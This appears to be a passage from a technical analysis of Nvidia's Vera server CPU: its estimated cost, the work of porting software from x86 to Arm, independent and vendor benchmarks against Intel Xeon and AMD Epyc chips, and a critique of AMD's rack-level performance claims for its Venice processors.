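Having one model simplifies manufacturers' work. Chris Marriott of Nvidia told Burke that HPE can build a single product instead of planning for 30 versions of the processor. Software developers have only one chip to test and tune for.

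### What Vera costs

Nvidia does not publish a price for Vera. The best figures come from SemiAnalysis, which told Reuters in June that one chip would cost "well north" of $20,000 before bulk discounts and a full rack around $10 million, depending on its memory.

The rack has 256 CPUs and costs about $39,000 per CPU. If the chip itself costs $20,000, about $19,000 is left for its memory and its share of the network, storage, cooling and cabinet.

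HPE's Carter promised that the DL394 would be priced competitively with x86 systems and within the usual range for a company server. But at SemiAnalysis's estimate, the processors in a two-socket model would cost more than $40,000 before discounts. Both could be right, since a well-equipped x86 server is also expensive and HPE presumably gets a discount. Carter gave no number, so a buyer can't check the promise without a quotation.

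Rental prices for Vera are equally hard to find, but the hardware cost gives a lower limit. A $10 million rack that runs continuously for four years costs $1.11 per CPU per hour, or about 1.3 cents per core, before electricity, staff, buildings and profit.

CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed a general-purpose x86 server with current Epycs at $8.18 per hour in December 2025, before Vera was on sale. Akamai's *Cloud CPU pricing* lists 256 x86 virtual CPUs at $8.64 per hour, or about 3.4 cents each. A virtual CPU usually corresponds to one thread, so Vera's 176 threads would bring in $5.94 per hour at Akamai's rate, over five times the hourly cost of the hardware. A cloud company could apparently rent out Vera profitably at normal x86 prices if it kept the machines busy.

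However, Vera could not compete on price with the cheapest Arm servers. Oracle charged one cent per core per hour when it introduced its first Arm machines in 2021, according to TechRadar's *Oracle announces first Arm-based cloud offering*. Vera's hardware alone costs more than that per core per hour.

### Moving programs from x86 to Arm

The work of moving software to Arm depends mainly on whether a company has the source code. Scripts in languages such as Python and JavaScript are the easiest to move because they stay the same, and all major Linux distributions include an Arm version of the interpreter. Many Python packages contain compiled parts, though, which need Arm versions too. Popular packages have had them for years, but someone may need to compile an old or obscure one from source.

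Programs in C, C++, Rust or Go need recompiling for Arm. For well-written code this can be as simple as changing the compiler target and rerunning the tests. Code that uses x86 instructions directly takes more work. Video encoders and databases, for example, often have inner loops written for AVX, a set of x86 vector instructions, and a programmer has to supply an Arm equivalent.

Programs with several threads can have a less obvious problem. Suppose one thread writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to show that the result is ready. A second thread waits for the flag and then reads the result. On x86, other cores always see the two writes in that order. On Arm, they may see the flag first unless the program contains an instruction that enforces the order. A program without that instruction may work for years on a Xeon but occasionally read an old result on Vera. Such bugs are hard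 to find because they depend on timing.

Companies that don't have the source code for a commercial program they rely on must wait for its publisher to release an Arm version and agree to support it on Vera.

#### Container images

Most cloud software runs in containers. A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. These files are compiled for a particular instruction set, so an x86 image won't run on Arm. Developers usually build two images and publish them under one name. When a server requests the image, it gets the version for its instruction set.

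A company with both x86 and Arm servers needs two versions of every image that might run on either. If one of the dozens of images in a large service has no Arm version, that part of the service stays on x86. The company's automatic build system also needs Arm machines, because building and testing Arm images through translation on x86 is slow.

#### Sandboxes that need x86

Vera's main market is sandboxes for agents, which are harder to move to Arm than a company's own services because their contents are less predictable. An agent may download a tool that exists only for x86. It may also be fixing a program that will run on x86 servers, and tests on Arm can miss bugs that the program's users would see.

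Training has a similar problem. A developer may have thousands of coding tasks, each with a prepared x86 image containing old versions of many packages. Rebuilding an image for Arm can change the outcome of its tests, so the developer has to run each task's known correct solution in the new image and confirm that the tests still pass. Otherwise the training system will give wrong rewards. A script can do most of this, but the developer will lose tasks that depend on x86-only files.

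Translation software such as QEMU can run many of these x86 programs on Vera, but slowly. If translation halved a program's speed, a Vera core 1.5 times as fast as its x86 rival would run the program at only 0.75 times the rival's speed. An operator would do better to send those sandboxes to x86 servers and the rest to Vera. A cloud company like CoreWeave, which has all three kinds of CPU, is well placed to do this.

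#### Virtual machines and Windows

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Linux's built-in virtualization software, KVM, works on Arm processors such as Vera, but it runs the virtual machine's instructions directly on the core, so the operating system inside must also be an Arm version. A company can't start an existing x86 virtual machine on Vera at normal speed. It also can't move a running virtual machine from a Xeon server to a Vera server, as administrators often do between two Xeon servers when one needs repair. Vera servers therefore need a separate pool with its own spare capacity.

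Windows is a bigger obstacle. Microsoft makes an Arm version of Windows for PCs that can translate x86 programs, but it has traditionally sold Windows Server for x86. Most Windows Server users also depend on other Windows programs that exist only for x86, so they have little reason to consider Vera for that work. Nvidia aims the chip at AI companies, which use Linux almost exclusively.

#### Support for Olympus

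A program compiled for an earlier Arm server chip, such as Grace, will normally run on Vera without changes, but developers can recompile it for Vera's Olympus core to get the best speed. GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compiler projects, have added Olympus as a target, which lets them choose and order instructions to suit the core. TecAdmin reports that version 26.11 of Nvidia's HPC SDK, its set of compilers and libraries for scientific programs, also includes tuning for Vera. A new compiler for Fortran, the language of many weather and climate models, is in public beta.

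Nvidia's engineers used OpenBLAS, an open-source linear algebra library, to measure the effect of tuning. The library has hand-written code for Grace's cores but none for Olympus. Tom's Hardware gives the results for multiplying small matrices of 64-bit numbers on one core.

| Chip and code | Operations per cycle | Share of the core's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, code for Grace | 13.03 | 81% |
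| Vera, code for Grace | 15.69 | 65% |
| Vera, new code for Olympus | 21.75 | 91% |

Vera was 20% faster per cycle than Grace with the old code and 67% faster with the new code. The old code was written for a core with four vector units, and Vera's Olympus core has six. If each operation takes four cycles, a core needs 16 independent operations in progress to keep four units busy and 24 to keep six busy. The engineers rearranged the calculation to supply more independent operations.

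The 39% gain from tuning is close to a best case because it applies to a small calculation that does little except arithmetic. Scientific users stand to gain the most from such tuning, but they may have to wait until the libraries they use include it.

Linux runs on Vera, but fixes that keep two busy threads off the same core were still being added in the summer of 2026. Companies often stay on one version of Linux for years, so a buyer should check that its supplier has added these fixes to the version it uses.

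#### What earlier Arm servers have shown

Much of the work of moving Linux software to Arm was finished before Vera appeared. Amazon has rented out servers with its own Arm chip, Graviton, since 2018. When Oracle introduced Arm servers in 2021, it worked with GitLab and Jenkins, whose software builds and tests programs automatically. It also gave developers four Arm cores and 24 GB of memory for free. Efforts like these gave open-source maintainers a cheap way to test on Arm.

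Google's experience is the best guide to how much work a large company still faces in moving to Arm. In 2025 its engineers reported that moving internal programs from x86 to a mixture of x86 and Arm took almost 40,000 code changes. They spent most of their time on tests that assumed x86, complicated build systems and release settings, rather than on the problems they had expected, such as memory ordering. Few companies can match Google's tools or its access to its own source code, so the result is encouraging mainly for companies that write most of their own software.

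Nvidia also has more experience with Arm servers than its few named Grace customers suggest. Ian Buck says the company has shipped hundreds of thousands of Grace servers without GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*). Software that already runs on those servers should also run on Vera.

Companies outside the technology industry may still hesitate. C.R. Howdyshell, who heads Advizex, a firm that installs Nvidia systems, told Martin that most of his customers set a technical standard and keep to it until an alternative is proven. He called Vera "a heavier lift initially" and expects the first buyers to be companies that like to adopt new technology early. One of Reuters' sources in China said software compatibility was one reason interest in Vera might not lead to large orders.

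## How Vera performs against Xeon and Epyc

In its first outside test, in May 2026, Vera was about 10% ahead of AMD's Epyc 9575F on average and 55% ahead of Intel's Xeon 6980P. AMD's newest Epycs, the Venice generation, were often faster than Vera when Tom's Hardware tested them in November. Nvidia claims a much larger lead, up to six times the speed of x86 chips. The difference is partly because Nvidia often compares single cores instead of whole processors, and partly because it usually compares Vera with an Epyc that doesn't have AMD's fastest cores.

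### Nvidia's claims

| 2026 | Claimed lead over x86 | Work | Rival | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.5× speed, 2× per watt | Sandboxes | x86 CPUs in general | Not specified |
| May | Up to 1.8× | Compiling, Python tools, code analysis | A "latest generation" x86 CPU | Apparently per CPU |
| July | Up to 1.8× | Four kinds of agent work | Epyc 9755, 128 cores | Per core |
| July | Up to 6× | Agent work in general | x86 chips such as Epyc | Not specified |
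| August | 1.14× to 1.24× | Kernel builds, web browsers | Epyc 9655P, 96 cores | Per CPU |
| November | 1.9× speed, 2.4× per watt | Airflow simulation | x86 systems | Per system |

In March, Nvidia also promised four times the density per rack, according to Wccftech. That figure describes how much hardware fits in a rack, not how fast it runs.

NVIDIA gives the 1.8 on its page for the Vera rack, where it reads like a comparison of whole processors. In the July white paper the same number is a lead per core over the Epyc 9755, which has 40 more cores than Vera. If every core kept that lead, the whole chip would be ahead by

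1.8 × 88 / 128 = 1.24

or 24%. A buyer who took the 1.8 to apply to whole processors would expect far too much.

*NVIDIA Vera CPU Rolls Over Traditional x86 Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported the largest gain, a sixfold improvement in agent workloads with 40% lower latency. If Vera's lead per core is at most 1.8 times, core speed can't explain a sixfold gain, but memory might. In a graph test that ServeTheHome took from the white paper, 32 Vera cores ran up to 29.3 times as fast as one, while the Epyc system reached only a little over 10 times. If one Vera core were twice as fast as one Epyc core on that program, 32 Vera cores would be almost six times as fast as 32 Epyc cores. This explanation is only a guess, and few agent workloads consist mainly of graph traversal.

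Nvidia made a better comparison at Hot Chips in August, using the 96-core Epyc 9655P. That chip is close to Vera in core count, and Vera's leads were correspondingly modest. Wang reports that Vera was 24% faster at running many web browsers without a display, as an agent would. It compiled an Arm version of the Linux kernel 22% faster and an x86 version 14% faster. These are the most useful of Nvidia's figures because they compare whole chips of similar size on named tasks. The browser test also showed that an agent completes a browsing task 4.5 times as fast if its browser skips fonts, video and the graphical interface, a far bigger gain than Nvidia claims from changing the CPU.

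The November claim concerns OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids. According to TecAdmin, Nvidia measured 1.9 times the performance of x86 systems and 2.4 times the performance per watt on a large airflow model called motorBike, so the Vera system drew about 79% as much power as the x86 systems. For WRF, a weather model, Nvidia projects 1.6 times the performance and twice the efficiency.

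### SPEC scores and the choice of rival

SPEC CPU 2026 is a standard set of programs for comparing processors. Its "rate" version runs many copies of each program at once and measures the total work done. Chipmakers can submit their results for review to make them official. Nvidia published integer results for a two-socket Vera system in July, but these are estimates from pre-production hardware, and Nvidia had not submitted them for review.

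On one thread, Vera beat the Epyc 9755 in every integer program. ServeTheHome's Ryan Smith calculated that Vera would still lead if the Epyc ran as fast as AMD's highest-clocked models, whose clock speeds are roughly 20% higher. With all cores in use, Vera's lead nearly disappeared.

| Two-socket system | Cores | Integer rate score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, Nvidia's estimate | 176 | 925 | 5.3 |
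| Epyc 9755, Nvidia's estimate | 256 | 898 | 3.5 |
| Epyc 9755, official | 256 | Over 1,000 | Over 3.9 |
| Epyc 9965, official | 384 | Over 1,200 | Over 3.1 |
| Epyc 9575F, from official scores per core | 128 | About 610–640 | 4.8–5.0 |

According to Nvidia's figures, a Vera core does 1.5 times as much work as an Epyc core, but two Vera chips do only 3% more than two Epycs.

ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* raises two objections to the comparison, the first of which concerns the compiler. Nvidia compiled the programs for both chips with GCC, whereas AMD's official scores come from AMD's own compiler. As a result, Nvidia's figure for the Epyc 9755 differs from the official one by about 16%. GCC is a defensible choice, since an agent that compiles code today will probably use it. But official scores have been reviewed, and companies often write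 them into their purchasing requirements.

Comparing Vera's GCC score with AMD's tuned score isn't entirely fair either. Nvidia might also gain from a tuned compiler, so the true gap is probably between the gaps shown by the two comparisons.

The article also objects to the choice of the Epyc 9755, because its 128 cores run about 10–28% slower under load than those of the 96-core 9655 or the 64-core 9575F. The 9575F is the natural comparison, and Vera leads it by only 6–10% per core. The Epyc was faster in a few of the programs, even though it dates from 2024.

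This is still a good result for Nvidia. Vera slightly outperforms AMD's fast-core model per core and has 24 more cores, so the whole chip does about 45–50% more work. Vera is weaker against chips with many slower cores, such as the Epyc 9965, which does at least 30% more total work. Total work is the relevant measure for operators who want to finish as many sandbox jobs as possible per socket.

#### Work per watt

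A Vera core has about twice the power limit of a core in the Epyc 9965, but on these scores it does at most 1.7 times as much work.

Two Veras have a combined TDP of 900 watts and two Epyc 9965s have 1,000, which gives Vera 1.03 points per watt and the Epyc at least 1.20. Vera's memory uses less power, so including 50 watts of memory for each Vera and 100 for each Epyc narrows the gap to 0.93 versus at least 1.00. These figures use rated rather than measured power, and the scores come from different compilers. Even so, Vera appears unable to deliver twice the performance per watt of x86 on ordinary integer work when compared with AMD's most efficient model of 2024.

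#### Two threads on a core

Nvidia used the older SPEC CPU 2017 to test its promise that a thread will run at a steady speed regardless of the load on the core's other thread. It ran a program on one thread, then ran it again with the core's second thread busy. According to Wang, the program slowed down less on Vera than on a "traditional CPU". Nvidia did not identify that CPU, so the test supports the idea of dividing the core but not a comparison with any particular Xeon or Epyc.

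### The first outside test

Michael Larabel, who founded Phoronix, published the first outside benchmarks of Vera on May 26, 2026. In *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, Larabel (2026) explains that Nvidia invited him to its Santa Clara headquarters to run them. He used a single Vera with a 450-watt limit, Ubuntu 24.04, GCC 16.1 and a Linux 6.18 kernel with Nvidia's patches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* describes the kernel as mainline, meaning the standard public version, but Larabel's account is first-hand.

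Larabel had one day to test a pre-production chip, according to Sims in *Nvidia Vera CPU impresses in early Nvidia-sanctioned benchmarks*. He could not measure power because Nvidia hadn't finished the chip's power management. Nvidia also limited the tests to the kinds of work it wants to sell Vera for, and Larabel called them a "small subset" of what he would normally run. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* also says that Nvidia "dictated" the kinds of workload.

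Nvidia had little chance to distort individual results, because Larabel already used these programs to test other server chips and anyone can run the same tests. However, the restriction let Nvidia leave out programs on which Vera might be slow. The average therefore reflects Vera's performance in its target market and is weak evidence of its performance on server workloads in general.

#### The averages

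By the geometric mean of Larabel's test results, Vera was 63% faster than Grace, 10% faster than the Epyc 9575F and 55% faster than the Xeon 6980P.

A chip can be well ahead on this average without being faster in most tests. If Vera tied with the Epyc in nine tests and was 2.6 times as fast in the tenth, the geometric mean would give it a 10% lead. The May results were a milder case. Tom's Hardware found that Vera did not come first in most of the tests but was far ahead in three: a numerical program in the scripting language Lua, the ClickHouse database and a collection of Java programs called Renaissance. Sims also lists file compression with 7-Zip and memory bandwidth among Vera's strengths. He says the Epyc 9575F and 9755 each beat Vera in some tests and lost to it in others.

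Vera has 88 cores to the 9575F's 64, so its 10% lead means it did about 20% less work per core. In the SPEC scores, it was 6–10% ahead per core. The most likely reason for the difference is that several of Larabel's programs can't keep 88 cores busy. SPEC's rate test avoids that problem by running separate copies of a program. An operator with hundreds of independent sandboxes is closer to the SPEC case, while someone running one big program may find that the extra cores add little.

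#### Compiling and memory

Vera compiled a default Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest result Phoronix had recorded in that test. Nvidia says Vera is twice as fast per core as a 128-core processor, which works out to about 1.4 times as fast for the whole chip. The job suits Vera because a kernel build can use many cores to compile thousands of separate files, but then has to link them together, which a single fast core does sooner. The chips weren't doing exactly the same job, though, because the default kernel for Arm contains different code from the one for x86.

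In another compilation test, of the chip simulator gem5, the Epyc 9575F was the only processor with a better result per core than Vera.

Larabel also ran STREAM, a memory bandwidth test. Its "triad" part reads two long lists of numbers, multiplies one by a constant, adds the other and writes the result to a third list. This involves so little arithmetic that the speed depends almost entirely on memory. Vera reached about 1.1 TB/s, or 90% of its rated bandwidth, a higher percentage than Phoronix had seen on any other CPU. This independent result nearly matches one of Nvidia's larger claims.

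### Scientific programs and the first power readings

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, running scientific computing programs, including OpenFOAM and WRF, on a two-socket system. It compared the results with those of two-socket Epyc 9575F, Epyc 9755 and Xeon 6980P systems. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* lists about 1.5 TB of memory for every system. The Xeons used MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers per second, so they were not at a disadvantage from slower, ordinary memory.

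Vera had the highest geometric mean, even though two of the other systems had 80 more cores. It did best in programs that move a lot of data. In OpenFOAM, according to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*, Vera was ahead of the Xeons and, for some simulated models, the Epycs too. AMD led in some other programs.

These results matter because Nvidia had published no floating-point scores in July. Vera also didn't always outperform AMD in OpenFOAM, so the November claim of 1.9 times the performance of x86 systems in that program seems to reflect a favorable case.

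#### Clock speed

The October test also revealed Vera's clock speed, which Nvidia had not disclosed. It generally peaked at 3.2–3.3 GHz, compared with 3.9 GHz for the Xeon and 5.0 GHz for the Epyc 9575F. Vera's speed per core clearly comes from doing more work in each cycle, as Nvidia said it would.

If Vera ran at 3.25 GHz in the SPEC tests and the Epyc at 5.0 GHz, a 6–10% lead per core would mean Vera did 1.6 to 1.7 times as much work per cycle. The real ratio is probably lower, because an Epyc with all its cores busy is unlikely to hold 5.0 GHz.

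#### Power

The two Veras drew 842 watts on average and 1,044 at their peak. The two Epyc 9755s drew about the same, the 9575Fs slightly more, and the Xeons close to 1,000 watts. Since Vera did the most work overall and used no more power than any rival, its average efficiency in these programs must have been the best of the four. TweakPC reports that Vera led in performance per watt in several measurements.

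The two Vera chips' peak power draw exceeded their combined rating of 900 watts. Either the chips briefly went over their limit or the reading included their memory. If it included memory and the x86 readings did not, Vera was more efficient than the comparison suggests.

The power readings don't fit Nvidia's OpenFOAM figures very well. A Vera system could plausibly draw 79% as much power as a Xeon system, especially if Nvidia counted memory too. But a pair of Epyc 9755s drew about as much power as the Veras, so that saving over an Epyc system would have to come almost entirely from outside the processors.

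### Tom's Hardware's tests

Tom's Hardware had its own Vera server to test in October. Its *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, which Jake Roach published on October 30, compares a two-socket Nvidia reference system with Intel's Granite Rapids Xeons and AMD's Epyc 9005 series. It covers more workloads than the May test, including SPEC CPU, Python, databases, encryption, compilation, video encoding and 3D rendering.

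Roach concluded that Nvidia's claims weren't "full of hot air". Vera had the best Python results and more memory bandwidth than any rival. The Python results are a good sign for agent workloads because many programs that control agents, including the CrewAI and LangGraph frameworks, are written in Python. Nvidia also designed the Olympus core to run branch-heavy interpreters like Python's.

Two days earlier, Tom's Hardware had published a few results from the same session in an article about Oracle's Vera servers. In the SQLite database, Vera benefited from how quickly it moves data around the chip. In STREAM, the two Veras had more than twice the bandwidth of two Xeon 6980Ps with MRDIMMs, although their rated bandwidth is only 1.45 times as high. If the Veras reached 90% of their peak, as in Larabel's test, the Xeons reached no more than 65% of theirs.

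Thread placement is part of the explanation. Vera's bandwidth rose greatly with a setting that spreads a program's threads as far apart on the chip as possible. Users who leave thread placement to the operating system may get much less than the advertised bandwidth.

Roach also said that x86 remains ahead in cores per socket. AMD's higher core count puts the Epyc 9965 in front on SPEC's total score, and the next generations from AMD and Intel extend that lead.

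### What customers have measured

Several companies have tested Vera on their own workloads, which is closer to what a buyer needs than a standard benchmark. But all of them had some reason to report favorable results.

Perplexity's coding job finished about 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on an x86 chip, the result that best matches Nvidia's March claim. Shrout calls the customer data "early but notable". The data was released as part of Nvidia's July campaign, and a customer with disappointing results would be unlikely to take part. Prime Intellect's memory results are easier to trust because the company, though an Nvidia partner, published its test program.

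Redpanda, which makes data-streaming software, compared Vera with Epyc 9005 and Xeon 6 systems in a benchmark that ServeTheHome describes as "NVIDIA-blessed". Vera was well ahead in database queries and in tail latency, the delay on the slowest few requests. In a test of how much data the cores could pass to one another, Vera was behind with only a few cores but well ahead with 64. This fits the chips' layouts, since a few cores on an Epyc can share one small die but 64 can't. A customer whose programs each use four or eight cores wouldn't see this advantage.

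Vera's biggest lead is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that will use Vera in two supercomputers from 2027. NVIDIA reports that one Vera outperforms a single-socket x86 CPU there by more than three times, with over four times the memory per core and six times the memory per node (one server in a supercomputer).

If the Vera node in the Los Alamos comparison has six times the memory of the x86 node, but only four times as much per core, it has about 1.5 times as many cores. If both nodes have the same number of sockets, the x86 chip has about 60 cores. It is therefore probably not one of the 128-core flagships in the other tests, and may be an older chip in a machine that the laboratory plans to replace. That is the right comparison for Los Alamos because it shows what the upgrade will bring, but it doesn't show how Vera would perform against a new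 Xeon or Epyc.

### The first tests against Venice

Nearly all these comparisons test Vera, a 2026 chip, against Epycs from 2024. On November 10, Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* reported more than 100 benchmarks of two Venice chips and concluded that the new 9686F "outclasses" Vera. The 9686F has 96 cores and a high clock speed, so this was the first comparison of Vera with a rival chip of its own size and generation. The AMD chip was strongest in scientific computing, where Vera had come first a month earlier.

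Vera kept "some competitive positions", but Venice was often ahead, sometimes by "orders of magnitude". Differences in core speed can't make one chip ten or more times faster than another of similar size. The cause is more likely software, such as a program that has fast vector code for x86 but not for Arm. The gap would still matter to a buyer who depends on that program.

The other Venice chip, the 256-core 9996, scored 93% higher than the Epyc 9965 in two-socket runs of SPEC's integer rate test. If that ratio also applied to the official scores, two 9996s would reach at least 2,300 points, 2.5 times Vera's 925. Vera would still lead per core, with 5.3 points to the 9996's roughly 4.5. This estimate is rough because it mixes results from different testers and compilers.

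Phoronix tested Venice in November too. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Testy*, the 9996 averaged at least twice the speed of the Xeon 6980P and delivered 2.75 times the performance per watt across nine programs. The 9686F, with half the cores of the older 192-core Epyc 9965, was 16% faster. Vera's 55% lead over the Xeon 6980P came from a different set of programs, so the two results can't be used to rank Vera against Venice.

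### What nobody has measured independently

#### Cost

Outside testers have not been able to compare performance per dollar because Nvidia doesn't publish Vera's price. The best available estimate is SemiAnalysis's $20,000 per chip before discounts. At that price, based on SPEC integer scores, an Epyc 9755 would offer more work per dollar than Vera if it cost less than about $21,600, and an Epyc 9965 would if it cost less than about $26,000. The Epyc 9575F does less total work than Vera and would have to cost less than about $13,500.

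Memory prices could easily change the ranking. A fair comparison would use price quotes for complete servers with equal memory and include several years of electricity costs.

#### Power at the wall

Phoronix's October power readings cover only the processors while they run scientific programs. They don't include fans, network cards or power supply losses, which also add to the electricity bill. They also don't cover an agent's typical work, where a core may be busy for a fraction of a second and then wait for the model. The power a chip uses while it waits could matter as much as its efficiency at full load, and Nvidia was still adding power management for Vera to Linux in May.

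No independent results exist for a full rack either. AMD's published estimates favor its own chips at a fixed rack power, but they use modeled figures for both Vera and Venice.

#### A complete agent

No standard benchmark measures how much a CPU contributes to an agent's work from beginning to end, so reviewers use compilation, Python and database workloads as substitutes. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* acknowledges that its tests isolate the layers beneath an agent and don't model the whole process.

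One obstacle to comparing CPUs on agent tasks is that an agent rarely runs the same commands twice, so one CPU could end up with an easier task than another. The time a task takes also depends on the GPU, the network and the websites the agent visits. Adiletta and colleagues avoided most of these problems by replaying tasks on a desktop chip, but nobody has published a similar test of Vera against an Epyc.

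Tom's Hardware (2026) announced at the end of October that it had begun to define a benchmark that measures an agent's CPU work without a GPU. Such a benchmark would show which chip completes tool calls fastest. A buyer would still need to know what share of the time their own agents spend on tool calls to predict how much sooner a user would get an answer.

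## AMD's reply and the competing server chips

AMD argues that buyers should compare racks, because the power and space in a data center limit how many CPUs they can install. In June 2026, without having tested a Vera, it estimated that a rack of its 192-core Epyc 9965 would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras using the same power, and that the 256-core Venice would do 3.30 times as much. AMD does fit many more cores into a rack, but later scores for general integer work suggest smaller leads of about 1.1 times for the Epyc 9965 and 1.6 times for Venice. Venice has been on sale since November, while Intel's next fast-core Xeon is due in 2027.

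### AMD's rack calculation

AMD set out its method in AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026). It multiplied two estimates:

rack performance = performance of one server × number of servers that 100 kW can power

AMD estimates that a two-CPU Epyc 9965 server draws 1.18 times as much power as a two-CPU Vera server, so a rack can run 85% as many on the same power. A two-CPU Venice server draws 1.41 times as much as the Vera server, so the rack can run 71% as many.

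AMD gives only these ratios. If each Vera server drew 1.25 kW, 100 kW would run 80 Vera servers with about 14,000 cores in total, 68 Epyc 9965 servers with about 26,000, or 57 Venice servers with about 29,000.

AMD's estimates for the Epyc 9965 are relative to Vera, which counts as 1. Dividing the rack figure by 0.85 recovers the estimate for one server, and dividing that by 2.18, the ratio of the Epyc's 192 cores to Vera's 88, recovers the estimate for one core.

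| Workload | Epyc 9965, per rack | Per server | Per core | Venice, per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017, integer | 1.60 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| Server-side Java | 2.93 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 3.76 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 2.37 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 3.30 |
| Key-value store (Redis) | 2.23 | 2.62 | 1.20 | 3.10 |
| Caching (Memcached) | 2.49 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 3.47 |
| Database (TPROC-C) | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.57 | 4.05 |
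| Geometric mean | 2.37 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 3.30 |

AMD's average depends on an Epyc 9965 core doing 28% more work than a Vera core, which is surprising for a chip that AMD designed to have as many cores as possible. In SPECrate, the only standard processor test among the six, a Vera core does 16% more work than an Epyc 9965 core, according to AMD's own figures.

### How AMD estimated Vera

AMD had no Vera to test, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so it estimated Vera's results by multiplying its older Grace results on the six workloads by 1.63. That was Vera's average lead over Grace in Phoronix's tests, which used a different set of programs.

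The 1.63 average can't show how much faster Vera is than Grace at running Redis or a MySQL database, and it may well be too low for them. Vera runs two threads per core instead of Grace's one, which usually helps programs that handle many small requests. Some of the programs in that average couldn't even keep 88 cores busy.

A better factor would probably not remove AMD's lead on these workloads, though. If Nvidia's claimed 50% gain in work per clock cycle applied to every workload and the clock speed stayed the same, Vera's 88 cores would do 1.83 times as much work as Grace's 72, and AMD's lead would fall from 2.37 times to 2.11 times. Vera would have to be almost 3.9 times as fast as Grace to match AMD.

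The SPEC comparison changes much more with newer data. On SPEC CPU 2026, two Epyc 9965s score about 1.3 times as high as two Veras. Multiplying by AMD's factor of 0.85 gives Epyc a lead per rack of about 1.1 times instead of 1.60. These scores come from running the two chips. However, the Vera score is Nvidia's own estimate, and the 2017 and 2026 tests contain different programs.

#### Power

AMD estimated each server's power from the processors' TDPs and an allowance for other components. This part of the method looks reasonably fair to Vera. The TDPs alone, 500 watts for Epyc and 450 for Vera, would give a ratio of 1.11. AMD used 1.18, so it must have assumed that the rest of an Epyc server draws more power, presumably because of its memory.

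Nvidia says Vera's memory draws 30 watts and DDR5 draws 100. Using those figures and counting only processors and memory, a Vera server would draw 960 watts and an Epyc server 1,200, a ratio of 1.25. Using that ratio would lower AMD's 2.37 to 2.23. Measured power could change the result again, since two Veras drew about as much as two 500-watt Epyc 9755s when Phoronix ran scientific programs on them.

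#### Workloads

HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* objected that AMD had relied on models for both new chips and that most of the benchmarks had little to do with AI. The second objection is only partly right. Agents use databases, caches and web services, and more agents mean more requests to them. But AMD left out compilation, Python and browsers, which are closer to what an agent runs in a sandbox and to what Nvidia designed Vera for.

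The choice also favors chips with many cores. When Tom's Hardware tested Vera hardware in October, x86 chips often outperformed it on front-end work such as serving web requests because they had more cores, while Vera did well on back-end work that moves a lot of data.

### The projection for Venice

AMD estimated Venice's results by multiplying the Epyc 9965's by about 1.7, a factor based on a SPEC estimate and internal tests. That factor has held up fairly well. In July, AMD estimated that two 256-core Venice chips would score 4,900 on SPECrate 2017, 51% more than the 3,240 scored by the best Epyc 9965 system. Tom's Hardware later measured a gain of 93% on SPEC CPU 2026.

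The projected lead over Vera is harder to accept. AMD puts the 256-core Venice's SPECrate throughput at 2.40 times Vera's per rack, which works out to 3.38 times per server and a 16% lead per core. Yet in the same paper AMD gives a 96-core Venice a lead of only 11% per core. The 256-core chip's cores should be slower than the 96-core chip's, because more of them share the power limit. The 256-core model peaks at 4.1 GHz, while the fastest models reach 5.3 GHz.

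AMD published a more modest figure in September, putting the 256-core Venice at 2.24 times Vera's speed on SPEC CPU 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*. By that figure, Venice does 0.77 times as much work per core as Vera and, using AMD's own power ratio, about 1.6 times as much per rack. Tom's Hardware warns that AMD combined Vera results from different sources and in some cases used different major versions of the GCC compiler, so the comparison is rough.

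#### Three later claims

Also in September, AMD reran its rack model with SPEC CPU 2026 in place of the 2017 version. HotHardware's *AMD Report Says Zen 6 EPYC Venice Smokes NVIDIA Vera* puts the rack performance of Venice at 3.4 times that of Vera, and that of the Epyc 9965 at about 2.3 times. These figures were still estimates, because AMD had not built the racks and measured them side by side.

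In November AMD claimed that a Venice server delivers "up to 3.7x more performance" than a Vera server. PCQuest's *As AI agents multiply* notes that this claim also relies on AMD's internal estimates for Vera. The claim is hard to reconcile with the June model, in which Venice's average lead per server was 4.6 times (3.30 / 0.71), larger than the maximum AMD claimed in November.

The November announcement also credits Epycs with about 3.3 times as many agents per watt as Vera. This number does not come from running agents. AMD (2026) explains in a footnote to an earlier version of the claim that it counts threads as a stand-in for agents and divides them by rated power:

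- Venice: 512 threads / 400 W = 1.28 per watt
- Vera: 176 threads / 450 W = 0.39 per watt

In AMD's comparison, Venice has 3.3 times as many threads per watt as Vera, with Venice at its lowest power setting and Vera at its highest. With both at their highest, 600 watts for Venice and 450 for Vera, the ratio is 2.2. With both at their lowest, 400 and 250 watts, it is 1.8. These ratios don't account for how much work each thread does.

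### The case for many cores

AMD is right that a buyer with thousands of agents to run may be better off with more cores, even if each is slower. The earlier agent, with 3 seconds of GPU work and 2 seconds of CPU work per round on a Vera core, would finish a task of 100 rounds in 500 seconds. On a Venice core with 0.77 times the speed, the CPU work would take 2.6 seconds per round and the task 560 seconds. But if the cores never sat idle, one Venice could serve about 550 such agents, compared with 220 for one Vera.

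Each user would wait 12% longer, but the operator could serve 2.5 times as many users per chip, or 1.9 times as many per watt of rated CPU power. Many operators would accept that trade. It looks worse for agents that spend most of their time on CPU steps, and for training runs in which a whole cluster waits for the slowest rollout.

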